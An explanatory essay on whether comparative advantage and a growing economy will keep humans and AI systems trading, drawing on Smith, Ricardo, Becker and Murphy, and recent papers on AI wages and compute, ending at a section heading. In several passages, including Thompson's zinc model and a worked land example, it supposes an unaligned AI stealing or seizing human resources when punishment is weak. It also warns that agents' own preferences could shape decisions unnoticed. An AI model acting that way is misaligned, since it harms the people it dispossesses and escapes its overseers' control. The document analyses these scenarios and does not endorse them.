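# Will specialisation and growing economic complexity keep humans and AI cooperating?

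## What is the claim that specialisation will keep humans and AI cooperating?

Human societies produce most of what they use by dividing work among specialists who trade with each other. Some economists and technologists expect AI systems to join this arrangement and stay in it, even if they come to outperform people at every kind of work. They argue that an AI system that could do everything itself would still get more done by leaving some of the work to humans and trading with them. They also argue that a more complex economy would have room for more kinds of specialist, and so for more of this trade.

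The claim comes in several versions. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which disputes it, cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argued in 2024 that most humans might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. It also cites Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in 2025 attributed humans' lasting advantage to how much people care about other people. The version that relies most on complexity comes from the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a short book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark S. Miller. Duettmann runs the institute, a technology non-profit that Peterson co-founded, and Miller is a computer scientist. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared biological ecosystems with markets to find an evolutionary process that could produce more competent computer systems than people can design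 directly. Duettmann (2024), in an online update of *Gaming the Future*, credits Miller and Drexler with working out the book's key ideas.

### The argument about complexity

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller picture civilisation as a network of specialists who make requests of one another. Their everyday example, in the Foresight Institute's *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, is a customer handing over a parcel, an address and some money at a parcel counter. The clerk need not know that the parcel is a birthday present for the customer's father, and the customer need not know about trucks, flight schedules or barcodes. Each side draws on knowledge it does not have. They think AI systems can join this arrangement because it does not depend on what sort of mind is behind the counter.

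The Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* argues that when "two separately evolved sources of adaptive complexity" such as humans and AI meet, both may find that they can gain from their differences by cooperating. Even if AI eventually outcompetes humans at everything, it could still serve its own goals better by cooperating, provided that human complexity contributes anything at all to those goals. This is because a party that excels at everything can still benefit from specialising and trading with others who have a comparative advantage elsewhere, meaning that they give up less by doing a given task, even if they are slower at it. If deeper chains of specialists are also good for those who deal with them, growing complexity "may well lead to continued cooperation".

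These hedges matter, as does an earlier passage in the same chapter, where the three predict that AI will eventually automate most human tasks. They count it as a benefit that humans would no longer be a bottleneck on production, a step that limits total output however well the other steps go. But specialists are valuable in good part because other people's work has to wait for theirs. If humans are to stay valuable partners while AI takes over most of what they now do, either the remaining tasks must be worth a great deal or new ones must keep appearing. The three ask what humans could hope to contribute and leave the answer open, saying it might depend on whether "we" will be ordinary humans, humans with AI assistance or some merger of humans and AI.

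The last step of the argument also has a gap. Humans may well benefit from having more specialists to deal with, but this doesn't show that AI systems benefit from having *humans* among those specialists, because a chain of specialists can grow deeper by adding only AI systems.

### The terms

*Division of labour* means splitting production into tasks that different people, firms or machines do. The Foresight text borrows an example from Leonard Read, who followed a pencil from the tree through the production line to the finished product. Thousands of people help make it, most of them strangers to one another, and none of them knows how to make a pencil from start to finish.

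The term *adaptive complexity* comes from biology. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural Language and Natural Selection*, use it for systems of many interacting parts whose structure and arrangement suggest design for some function. Their example is the eye, which has a lens, a light-sensitive layer at the focal plane, and muscles that move it in step with the other eye. The camera is its man-made counterpart. The argument about AI needs a wider sense of the term, in which a system has adaptive complexity if it consists of many different parts that work together, and if evolution, learning or design has fitted each part to its function. A honeycomb has little adaptive complexity because it repeats one simple shape.

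Something can be complex without being in demand. A good film camera is as intricate, and its parts as well suited to their function, as before phones took over its job, but far fewer people buy one. Anyone who argues that humans are a rich source of adaptive complexity therefore still has to show that somebody else has a use for it.

Suppose a plumber wants her hall painted. She could do it herself in half a day, but she would miss call-outs worth £300. This is her *opportunity cost*, the economist's term for what a producer gives up by doing one thing instead of its best alternative. A decorator would need a whole day, in which he could otherwise earn £180. If she hires him at any price between £180 and £300, both come out ahead, even though she paints faster. The £120 difference is the *gains from trade*, the extra that the parties get by specialising and exchanging rather than working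 alone. They split it by bargaining over the price.

She must still find the decorator, explain what she wants, check the work and pay him. These are *transaction costs*, and if they come to more than £120 she will paint the hall herself. The Foresight paper sorts the obstacles into finding partners, striking a deal and making sure that everyone keeps their promises, and expects AI assistants to help with each. It also warns that AI agents with open source code might "out-cooperate" people, because they could inspect one another and prove in advance how they would behave, which humans cannot do. If dealing with another AI becomes much cheaper than dealing with a human, humans could lose business without getting any worse at their work.

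*Compute* is the processing capacity on which AI systems run. It is scarce, which is why a game may run slowly on a home computer that is also exporting a video. Compute limits an AI system in roughly the way that working hours limit the plumber. Chips that are busy with one job are not available for another, so an AI system has opportunity costs too, and the case for trading with a slower partner depends on them. Unlike the number of hours in a day, though, the supply of compute can grow, because factories can make more chips.

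### Five premises

Laid out as an argument, the claim needs the following.

1. Specialisation makes partners valuable to one another.
2. Humans stay worth trading with even if AI is better at everything.
3. Growing complexity keeps creating roles that humans can fill.
4. AI does not absorb those roles.
5. Trading with humans beats going without them or taking what they have.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller support some of these premises better than others. For premise 1, they offer the examples of the pencil and the parcel counter, and the fall in extreme poverty from about nine in ten people around 1820 to about one in ten in 2015. This is decent evidence about trade among humans, none of whom could get far alone, but much weaker evidence about trade with a partner that could. Premise 2 rests on comparative advantage, a standard economic principle whose conditions need checking. Premise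 3 extrapolates from the history of markets. They offer very little support for premise 4, and their own forecast of automation counts against it.

They accept premise 5 only under certain conditions. They think voluntary dealing lasts where every party is small compared with the rest and none can get its way by force, so they want many AI systems that keep one another in check. They observe that humans find their lives richer because animals are so unlike them, and yet humans have committed atrocities against animals. They attribute these atrocities to the lack of any framework for voluntary dealings between species. If they are right, such a framework is what protects the weaker party, and being an interesting source of complexity is no protection without it. Premise 5 therefore needs an argument that the framework would survive among parties of very unequal strength.

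### AI as a tool and AI as a party

The word "cooperation" covers two different situations. In one, AI is a tool, and its owners, not the AI, decide whether to hire people. The question is then whether humans remain worth hiring, and at what wage. Some humans may do very well even if most workers do badly, because the owners are human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) mostly concerns this situation. It describes human comparative advantage as retreating into two shrinking domains, tasks that rely on embodied human experience and tasks whose results are still hard to measure, and it describes both as precarious in the long term.

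In the other setting, AI has its own goals and can accept, refuse or break a deal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* treats humans and AI as two populations whose preferences may differ, and lets *alignment* (the degree to which an AI system's own goals include human interests) vary. With perfect alignment there is no conflict, and human safety does not depend on the gains from trade. Whether trade can last therefore matters for safety when alignment is partial or absent. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes the extreme case of a superintelligence (an AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans) that gives human welfare no weight.

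Humans do not necessarily lose out if AI is treated as a party in its own right. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models humans and AI agents as separate participants in an economy, starting with just two agents, and finds that adopting AI agents is not always optimal, even when they offer buyers more.

The Foresight text moves between the two settings. Its AI assistant that looks for business partners while the user sleeps is a tool, whereas the AI that might "better serve their goals by cooperating with us" is a party. The line between tool and party may also shift over time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives people a continuing role in deciding what AI agents should aim at, but warns that preferences arising inside the agents could influence those decisions unnoticed. The owner would then still sign the contracts, but the agents' preferences would increasingly shape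 the terms.

Data on jobs and wages come from firms that own or rent AI systems and use them as tools. These data are relevant to premises 3 and 4, but they provide almost no evidence about premise 5 in the setting where AI has its own goals. For that, we have to fall back on formal models and on how stronger human groups have treated weaker ones.

### Three strengths of "durable"

"Lasting cooperation" can be a weak or a strong claim. At its weakest, it means that *some gain from trade exists*. Humans could do at least one thing for an AI system, or for its owners, at a price that suits both sides, even if that price is only a few pence a day. The Foresight argument that human complexity contributes "at all" requires only this weak sense.

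A more useful promise is that *the gain is enough for humans to live well on*. The Foresight Institute's *10. ITERATE THE GAME* is surprisingly guarded on this point. It discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10 to the power 3,000 over a million years, while our galaxy holds something like 10 to the power 70 atoms. Growth on that scale looks impossible, whereas groups that multiply faster than the economy can always pull income per head back down. The chapter accepts this general picture, but argues that subsistence need not involve suffering and that there will be pockets of surplus, some perhaps far larger than our entire present world. The trade argument does not settle whether ordinary humans would live in one of those pockets.

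The most demanding version of the claim is that *the stronger party gains more from cooperating with humans than from any alternative*, including managing without them or robbing them. In the Foresight account, future players must likewise expect to gain more from using the arrangements they inherit than from trying to overthrow them.

Thompson's opening model shows why cooperation requires more than gains from trade. A superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and the humans then decide whether to punish a theft. The machine does best if it steals and goes unpunished, because it saves the purchase price. It does less well by trading, and worst if it is punished. The humans will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than losing the zinc. The machine foresees their choice, so it buys if they would punish a theft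 and steals if they wouldn't, even though trade would benefit both sides. The gain from trade is the same in either case, so the threat of punishment decides the outcome in this first model. Thompson goes on to look for restraints that could work even when punishment is impossible.

Trade can produce a gain without giving humans a living or keeping their land safe from seizure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI system produces 100 units a year by itself and 103 with human help. The gain from trade is 3 units, so the AI would lose by paying more than that for the help. If the humans need 10 units to live decently and have no other income, they cannot live on the trade. Suppose also that the land they occupy is worth 8 units a year to the AI and costs 2 to seize and hold. Taking the land leaves the AI with 106, which is more than it could get from trade even if the humans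 worked for nothing. If seizure cost 6 instead, the AI would do better to trade, as long as it paid the humans less than 1 unit. They would then be safe from seizure but still unable to make a living.

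## Why did specialisation make people depend on one another?

The AI system in the last example could make 100 of its 103 units without help. Hardly any human could produce that large a share alone, so the first premise, that specialisation makes partners valuable to one another, is true of people. Whether it also holds for an AI partner depends on why it holds for people.

### The pin workshop

Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Division of Labor*, described a small workshop where ten men made pins. One drew out the wire, another straightened it and a third cut it. There were about eighteen operations in all, so some of the men did two or three each. Smith estimated that together they made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 for each man. He reckoned that a man working alone, with no training in the trade, could not make 20 pins in a day and perhaps not one.

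Smith's comparison, in which dividing the work raised each man's output at least 240 times, mixes the effect of specialisation with those of training and equipment, because his lone worker doesn't know how to use the machinery. His figures for nails isolate the effect of specialisation better. A blacksmith who had never made nails managed two or three hundred bad ones a day. A smith who made nails as a sideline could seldom make more than 800 to 1,000, while boys under twenty who had never done anything else could make over 2,300. Making nails as a sole occupation rather than a sideline therefore more than doubled output, and the boys had no other obvious advantage.

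Smith gave three reasons why specialisation raises output. People get quicker at what they do all day. They lose no time walking from loom to field and changing tools. They also think of machines that make their one operation easier. Smith's example is a boy who had to open and close a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine so that it would work without him and he could go and play.

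The specialist gives up self-sufficiency in exchange for this gain. A man who spends his life putting heads on pins makes no food or clothes, and almost all the pins he works on are for strangers. Smith's counterpart to Read's pencil was a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat, which took shepherds, dyers, weavers and even the miners who dug the iron for the shepherd's shears.

### The size of the market

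Specialists need enough customers to buy what they produce. In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith imagined a nailer in the remote Scottish Highlands who made 1,000 nails a day, 300 days a year. He would have 300,000 nails to sell each year but could not sell even 1,000 there. So the Highlands had no nailers, and farmers there did their own butchering, baking and brewing. A porter could make a living only in a large town.

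Cheaper transport enlarges the market. Smith calculated that six or eight men could ship 200 tons of goods from London to Edinburgh's port and back in about the time that 100 men with 50 waggons and 400 horses needed to do it by road. He thought this was why trades multiplied first along coasts and rivers. On his account, people depend on more strangers as they become able to trade with more of them.

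In *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928), the American economist Allyn Young turned Smith's rule into a loop. He argued that a market consists of buying power, and that people can buy only if they have produced something to pay with. When weavers produce more cloth, they have more to offer the shoemakers. The shoemakers then find it worth dividing their own work further, so they produce more shoes and can buy more cloth. The division of labour thus "depends in large part upon the division of labour". Sandilands (2000) takes Young's central message to be that growth is a major source of growth.

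Much of the gain comes from tools. Nobody would make a hammer to drive a single nail, or fill a factory with specially built lathes and presses to make a hundred cars. With enough nails or cars to make, the tools pay for themselves, and at a larger scale still, machines that make the tools are worth building too. Each step can become a trade. Young observed that the successors of the early printers include makers of wood pulp, paper, ink, type-metal and printing machinery as well as printers. No printer could use the whole output of an ink factory, but an ink factory that serves every printer can be large enough to use the best methods.

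The loop can stall if buyers don't want much more of a product as it gets cheaper. It also slows down where raw materials are scarce, and because people take time to learn new trades and move to where the work is. Young thought that even an industrial dictator with perfect foresight could not fit half a century's progress into a few years.

Young also corrected Smith about machines. He thought workmen's inventions mattered less than the way dividing work breaks a complicated process into simple ones, some of which machines can take over. The step that creates a specialist's job may therefore also make that job easier to mechanise. Young's loop explains very well why trades multiply, but not how many people each trade will need.

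### The cost of working together

Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than market size does. If market size were the main limit, a large city should have only one specialist of each kind, because two people with the same skills could always divide their field further. Instead, large cities have many specialists with the same skills. A city's paediatricians could each take up a different childhood disease and would learn more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to take her to several doctors to find out. Becker and Murphy also returned to Smith's pin-makers, asking why England's several pin factories didn't merge and divide the work more finely. If merging would have cost more than it gained, then coordination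 was the limit there too.

The costs of coordinating specialists tend to grow with their number. People slack off when they get only a small share of what the team earns. Someone whose task is essential may hold out for more money, and messages get lost. These problems are smaller where people trust one another, courts enforce contracts and governments keep the law stable, so the same trades can be divided much more finely in one country than in another.

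In their model, a product requires a whole range of tasks, and no amount of effort on one task makes up for neglect of another. A team of n identical workers divides the range equally. Each worker has only 1/n of the tasks to do and can spend n times as long on each as a lone worker could. Part of that time goes on learning, and the skill then pays off over all the remaining hours. Output per worker therefore rises with the size of the team, but so do coordination costs. A simplified version is

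net output per worker = A·n^a − λ·n^b

Here A is the workers' general productivity, which rises with knowledge, and a is the strength of the gain from specialising. The level of coordination costs is λ, and b is the rate at which they grow as the team does. If b is greater than a, the costs eventually overtake the gains. The best team size is the point where one more specialist would add exactly as much cost as gain, so that aA·n^(a−1) = bλ·n^(b−1), which gives

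n = (aA/bλ)^(1/(b−a))

With A = 10, a = 0.5, b = 1 and λ = 1, this comes to 5 squared, or 25 specialists.

| Specialists | Output per worker | Coordination cost per worker | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A town of 1,000 such workers would have 40 teams of 25, and doubling its population would only add more teams. Market size matters in this example only when fewer than 25 workers are available. But halving the coordination costs raises the best team size to 100 and each worker's net output to 50. Doubling A, for example through better general knowledge, also raises the best team size to 100.

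The same numbers show how dependence grows. A member of the team of 25 who had to work alone would drop from 25 units to 9, a loss of 64 per cent. If coordination costs were halved, the drop would be from 50 to 9.5, or 81 per cent. Anything that makes it easier to work together makes people richer, but it also increases how much they would lose by going back to self-sufficiency.

Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out identical. They don't deny that people are born different, but they think the differences produced by practice matter far more. On this view, human specialists need one another mainly because nobody has time to practise everything. The model makes every task essential, but in a real city many people can do each one. A hospital that loses a surgeon can hire another, though it could not manage without any surgeons. People came to depend on trades much more than on the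 individuals in them, and an occupation can remain essential while each of its members has very little bargaining power.

Becker and Murphy support their argument with examples rather than a formal test. Sixteenth-century European cities had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of even a small American city listed thousands of specialised services. Probably no more than 15 per cent of nineteenth-century doctors were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent of American doctors in the later twentieth century. They attribute the rise in specialisation to growing knowledge and easier coordination, but concede that someone who prefers Smith's explanation could reinterpret many of their examples. Large cities, for instance, have larger markets and also make coordination easier.

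A recent model allows for both explanations. Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, treat ecosystems, economies and computer networks as sets of agents with different skills, and search for the mix that best meets a given demand. The best systems have specialists as varied as demand allows, and the links between agents determine how far that variety spreads. All three work at the company Callosum and use the result to argue for new AI hardware designs. Their specialists can be cells, firms or chips, so the finding supports specialisation in general and doesn't favour humans.

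### How much one person can know

Practice takes time, and so does learning what other people already know. A child born today knows as little as one born in 1700, but has much more to learn before reaching the edge of any science. Jones (2009) calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Would-be inventors can study for longer and have fewer years left for inventing, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin, who did.

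Jones later expressed this limit as a ratio in *As Science Evolves*. If a person has time to learn Q papers and the world contains N, the share that one person can know is Q/N. If Q is 1,000 and N is 10,000, ten people who each learned different papers could cover everything. If N grew to 40,000, it would take forty people, each knowing 2.5 per cent of the total.

Jones tested whether inventors behave this way using 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he interprets as a 6 per cent rise in specialisation per decade. The age at which people first patented something rose by about eight months per decade. This last figure is the least reliable, because Jones looked up birth dates on a public website and found a unique match for only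 about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and these were not a random sample.

Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Across fields, patents that drew on deeper knowledge had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Yet in 31 of 36 fields, people tended to get their first patent at age 29. Jones's explanation is that people will not study for many extra years to enter a field that pays no better than the others, so newcomers to a deep field learn a smaller part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest.

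Research papers show the same move towards teams. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) found that social scientists wrote 17.5 per cent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000. Expensive laboratories can't explain much of that rise. They also found, across 19.9 million papers, that researchers typically cite team-written work more often than work by single authors, and that this advantage has grown.

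The burden of knowledge may be only part of the explanation. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that teams have kept growing while the breadth of established researchers has changed only modestly, so teams can grow without their members becoming much more specialised. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) finds that teams with a higher share of first-time authors tend to produce more disruptive work. If the burden of knowledge were the only factor, these teams ought to do worse, though the correlation may arise because beginners join bolder projects.

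Narrow work can also harm the people who do it. Smith himself feared that a life spent on a few simple operations made workers stupid and ignorant. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) write in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that algorithms arguably do not suffer these harms, which removes one of the usual objections to extreme specialisation.

In *Why Information Grows* (2015), César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies, calls the most knowledge and know-how that one person can hold a *personbyte*. A product that takes more than one personbyte needs several people who each hold part of the knowledge, and some way of getting them to work together. Nobody has put an agreed number on the personbyte, so it is only a way of thinking about the problem.

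In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009), Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann had already used exports to measure indirectly how much know-how a whole country combines. Suppose country X exports jet engines, cars and shirts, Y exports cars and shirts, and Z exports only shirts. X is more diverse than Z because it exports three products rather than one. Its products are also rarer. On average, two of the three countries export each of X's products, whereas all three export Z's shirts. A country might export a rare product just because it happens to have a mineral deposit, so the method also measures how diverse the other exporters of each product are, then how rare their products are, and repeats this over many rounds. A country scores highly if it makes many things that few others can make, and if those others are also diverse.

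Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries with higher scores tended to be richer, and that countries poorer than expected from their scores tended to grow faster afterwards. This fits the idea that wealth comes from combining many people's know-how. But they inferred that know-how from exported goods. Their method also doesn't distinguish between know-how in workers and know-how in machines, so a country could keep a high score while employing fewer and fewer people to produce its exports.

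### Opening and closing borders

Occasionally a country starts or stops trading in a way that comes close to an experiment. Japan had allowed very little foreign trade for more than two centuries when American warships arrived in 1853 and pressed it to open its ports. The case is useful because records survive of prices before the opening and of trade after it.

In *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage* (2004), Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown tested whether Japan traded the goods that economic theory predicts. When a country opens to trade, it should, on the whole, import goods that had been expensive at home and export goods that had been cheap. They valued Japan's imports and exports for each year from 1868 to 1875 at the prices from before the country opened to trade. In every year the imports were worth more than the exports, as the theory predicts.

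A year later, *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* estimated that the gain was at most 8 or 9 per cent of national income. That is how much extra income the Japanese would have needed in 1851–53, at the prices of the time, to afford what trade would have let them consume. It is an upper limit because people with that much extra money could have bought the same goods, but might have found a mix they liked even better. The estimate leaves out whatever Japan later gained from foreign machines and methods, which may have been worth a good deal more.

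In December 1807, with Britain and France seizing American ships, President Jefferson's government banned American vessels from sailing to foreign ports. The ban lasted until March 1809. Douglas Irwin's *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005) uses monthly prices of exported and imported goods to estimate that the ban cost about 5 per cent of national income, at a time when exports and shipping earnings together came to about 13 per cent. The loss was smaller than the trade because some trade continued and because Americans made and bought substitutes at home. A longer embargo could have done more damage or given people more time to adapt.

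These losses are small compared with what Smith's pin-maker would lose by working alone, or even with the 64 per cent in the worked example. Japan and the United States had millions of people and most trades within their borders, so without foreign trade they lost only the extra gain from specialising across borders. A household cut off from everyone would lose nearly all the gain from specialising. How much a party needs outsiders depends on how many skills it already has, and an AI system with thousands of differently skilled copies might be closer to nineteenth-century Japan than to a pin-maker.

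### Tasmania

Trade can also matter because it spreads knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there, with a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They had no bone tools, though archaeologists have found older ones on the island, and they no longer ate scaled fish, which their ancestors had caught.

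Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the population was too small to keep difficult skills going. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person around. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better. The larger the population, the likelier it is that somebody will beat the old master and give the next generation a better example to copy. If copiers typically fall short by α, and their results vary by an amount β, average skill changes in each generation by

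−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning. Skill declines if N is too small. When α is 8 times β, for example, it takes about 1,670 learners to keep the skill at its present level. When α is 9 times β it takes about 4,550, which is more than the whole population of Tasmania. A small, isolated group could therefore keep its easy skills and slowly lose the hard ones.

Other researchers dispute both the model and its application to Tasmania. Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that the islanders' tools were adequate for the way they lived, and that differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. People may give up fishing because other food is easier to get, in which case missing fish-hooks don't show a loss of skill. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes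 in Cultural Complexity* (2016), objected that models like Henrich's make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. For example, children in small societies learn a great deal from their parents, who are rarely the best at everything. Henrich and several colleagues defended the approach in a reply.

Experimental evidence gives Henrich some support. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they designed arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups were better at preserving good designs and improving on them. This makes Henrich's mechanism credible, but a short game among students can't show what happened on one island over thousands of years. Tasmania may be an example of people depending on strangers for know-how as well as goods.

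### Time and knowledge

Becker and Murphy's model can also show what would happen without the human limits. The team of 25 produces 1,250 units and loses half of that to coordination, which leaves 625. A single worker with 25 times as many working hours and the capacity to learn all 25 specialities could give each task as much time as the team does, so she would also produce 1,250 units. By the same formula, she would lose only 1 unit to coordination, because she would have nobody to coordinate with. Working alone would leave her with 1,249 units, about twice what the team has left.

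People have limited time, take years to learn a trade and cannot copy what they know into someone else's head. Partners became valuable because they supplied the time and knowledge that each person lacked. Their value to an AI system would depend on whether it is also short of time and knowledge.

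## Is it worth trading with humans if AI is better at everything?

An AI system that has learned every trade no longer needs anyone else's knowledge, but it may still be short of compute, which can make a slower partner worth trading with. The English economist David Ricardo showed why in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), and most hopeful arguments about human wages after AI rest on his reasoning.

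### England and Portugal

Ricardo supposed that England needed 100 people working for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needed only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Since Portugal is better at both, it might seem to have no reason to buy anything from England.

If each country makes one batch of each good, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. Suppose instead that England makes both batches of cloth, Portugal makes both batches of wine, and they trade one batch of cloth for one of wine. England then needs 200 workers and Portugal 160. Both countries consume as much as before, and England has 20 workers to spare and Portugal 10.

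The swap works because opportunity costs differ. The workers who make a batch of cloth in Portugal could have made 1.125 batches of wine instead, while those who make one in England could have made only 0.83. Both countries gain if a batch of cloth trades for an amount of wine between those two figures. Portugal's absolute productivity doesn't affect which country should make which good, but it has a large effect on pay. When cloth and wine swap one for one, a year's work by a Portuguese wine-maker buys 25 per cent more than a year's work by an English weaver.

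Ricardo's argument assumed that people are reluctant to move themselves or their money abroad. Otherwise, he wrote, the English owners would gain by making the cloth in Portugal as well, and moving the capital and workers there. But a company can move its money from wages into data centres without sending it abroad.

### A ceiling on wages

Suppose a machine can do 100 designs or 100 inspections in an hour, while a person can do 1 design or 10 inspections. The machine is a hundred times better at designing and ten times better at inspecting. If the person takes over ten inspections, she spends an hour in which she could have made 1 design, but she frees a tenth of an hour of machine time, which is enough for 10 designs. Any payment worth between 1 and 10 designs therefore leaves both sides better off.

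Suppose machine time costs c dollars an hour, and customers don't care who does the inspecting. Ten inspections by machine cost 0.1c dollars, so nobody will pay a person more than that for the hour she takes to do them. She can earn at most $5 an hour if c is 50, and at most 10 cents if c is 1. Designing would pay her only a tenth as much.

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If a person produces L(j) an hour at task j and the machine produces A(j), her wage w cannot exceed

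w ≤ c × the largest value of L(j)/A(j)

The ratio is largest for the task at which she comes closest to matching the machine. Zhu (2026) derives a formal limit of this kind, the "Compute-Anchored Wage" bound, for tasks on which humans and AI agents can replace each other. He argues that wages need not fall to zero, as is commonly thought, even though copying an agent costs almost nothing. Each copy needs compute to run, so the price of compute anchors the wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a model of long-run growth.

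Hiring a person also has higher transaction costs than using a machine. If these come to $1 per hour of human work, the inspector's prospects are as follows.

| Price of machine time, per hour | Most anyone would pay for her hour | What is left for her after transaction costs | Her pay for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | $4 | $32 |
| $20 | $2 | $1 | $8 |
| $10 | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 | $0.10 | nobody hires her | $0 |

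The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than about $3 a day. In this example, she earns that much in an eight-hour day only if machine time costs at least $13.75 an hour. If it costs less than $10 an hour, nobody hires her, although she still has a comparative advantage in inspecting.

The price of machine time doesn't limit human pay where buyers want a person. Philip Trammell, an economist, writes in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that part of putting on a concert is employing human performers, even if robots could play just as well, so machines can't replace them. He nevertheless doubts that such work will keep labour's share of total income high. Other scarce goods would compete for people's money, and going to a concert would take time they could spend on something that machines do far better.

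### How scarce will compute be?

For everyone else, the ceiling depends on c. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) makes the best-known case for expecting good wages. Smith begins with a venture capitalist who employs a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does, for the same reason that the plumber hires the decorator. There is only one of him, so his time is a "producer-specific constraint", a limit on one producer but not the other.

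Noah Smith argues that AI is limited by compute, which human brains don't use. However fast companies build chips, he says, the supply at any moment is finite. In his example, a unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith adds that if AI made the economy grow by 10 or 20 per cent a year, people might become rich enough to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

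With machine time at $2,000, the most the human doctor could charge is a fifth of that, or $400. Her appointment is worth only $200, so competition from AI doesn't affect her. But $2,000 is only what one more unit of compute can earn now. As companies add chips, they run out of engineering work that is worth so much and move on to less valuable work. When the price of machine time drops below $1,000, AI doctors become profitable. When it reaches $100, nobody will pay the human doctor more than $20. For her to keep her income, compute has to stay scarce relative to its valuable uses, which is a much stronger condition than a finite supply.

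Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that compute will stay scarce in this stronger sense because demand for it grows faster than its cost falls. It calculates that chip designers can fit only about 140 times as many transistors into the same space before each one is as narrow as a single carbon atom, a smaller gain than the cost reduction of the past two years. But factories can still make more chips when transistors can't shrink any further. The article also points out that AI needs land, capital and electricity, however clever the software. People need land and energy too, so a shortage of these would do little to protect their wages.

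In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) puts more weight on prices. He imagines that Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up 4, so she should grow the bananas and he should grow the carrots. Adam then discovers a technology that makes him ten times as productive at growing both. He still gives up 4 carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

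Hendrickson extends this to workers and AI. Firms use people for task j when they cost less than AI per unit produced, that is, when w/L(j) < c/A(j). As AI improves, firms want more compute and less labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again cheaper for some tasks. He doesn't think running more AI agents would change this, because the extra agents also need compute and drive up its price.

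Multiplying both sides of Hendrickson's condition by L(j) gives the wage ceiling. People are sure of some work because their wages can fall, and nothing in the condition keeps wages from falling below a decent level. Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage is hardly something to rely on "if everyone is living at subsistence", and then asks when firms would invest in new tasks that need labour.

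Jobs can thus survive without any guarantee of good pay. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), compute is abundant relative to human time and AI is better than part of the population, yet nobody becomes unemployed. *On comparative advantage and AGI* considers present-day poverty. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and 78 per cent cannot afford a healthy diet, though every one of them has a comparative advantage in something. War, bad roads and poor government contribute a lot to this poverty, but they don't stop anyone from having a comparative advantage. Even the optimistic *AGI will not make labor worthless* includes the reply "I agree" to a reader's objection that guaranteed work need not provide enough to eat.

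### Land and energy

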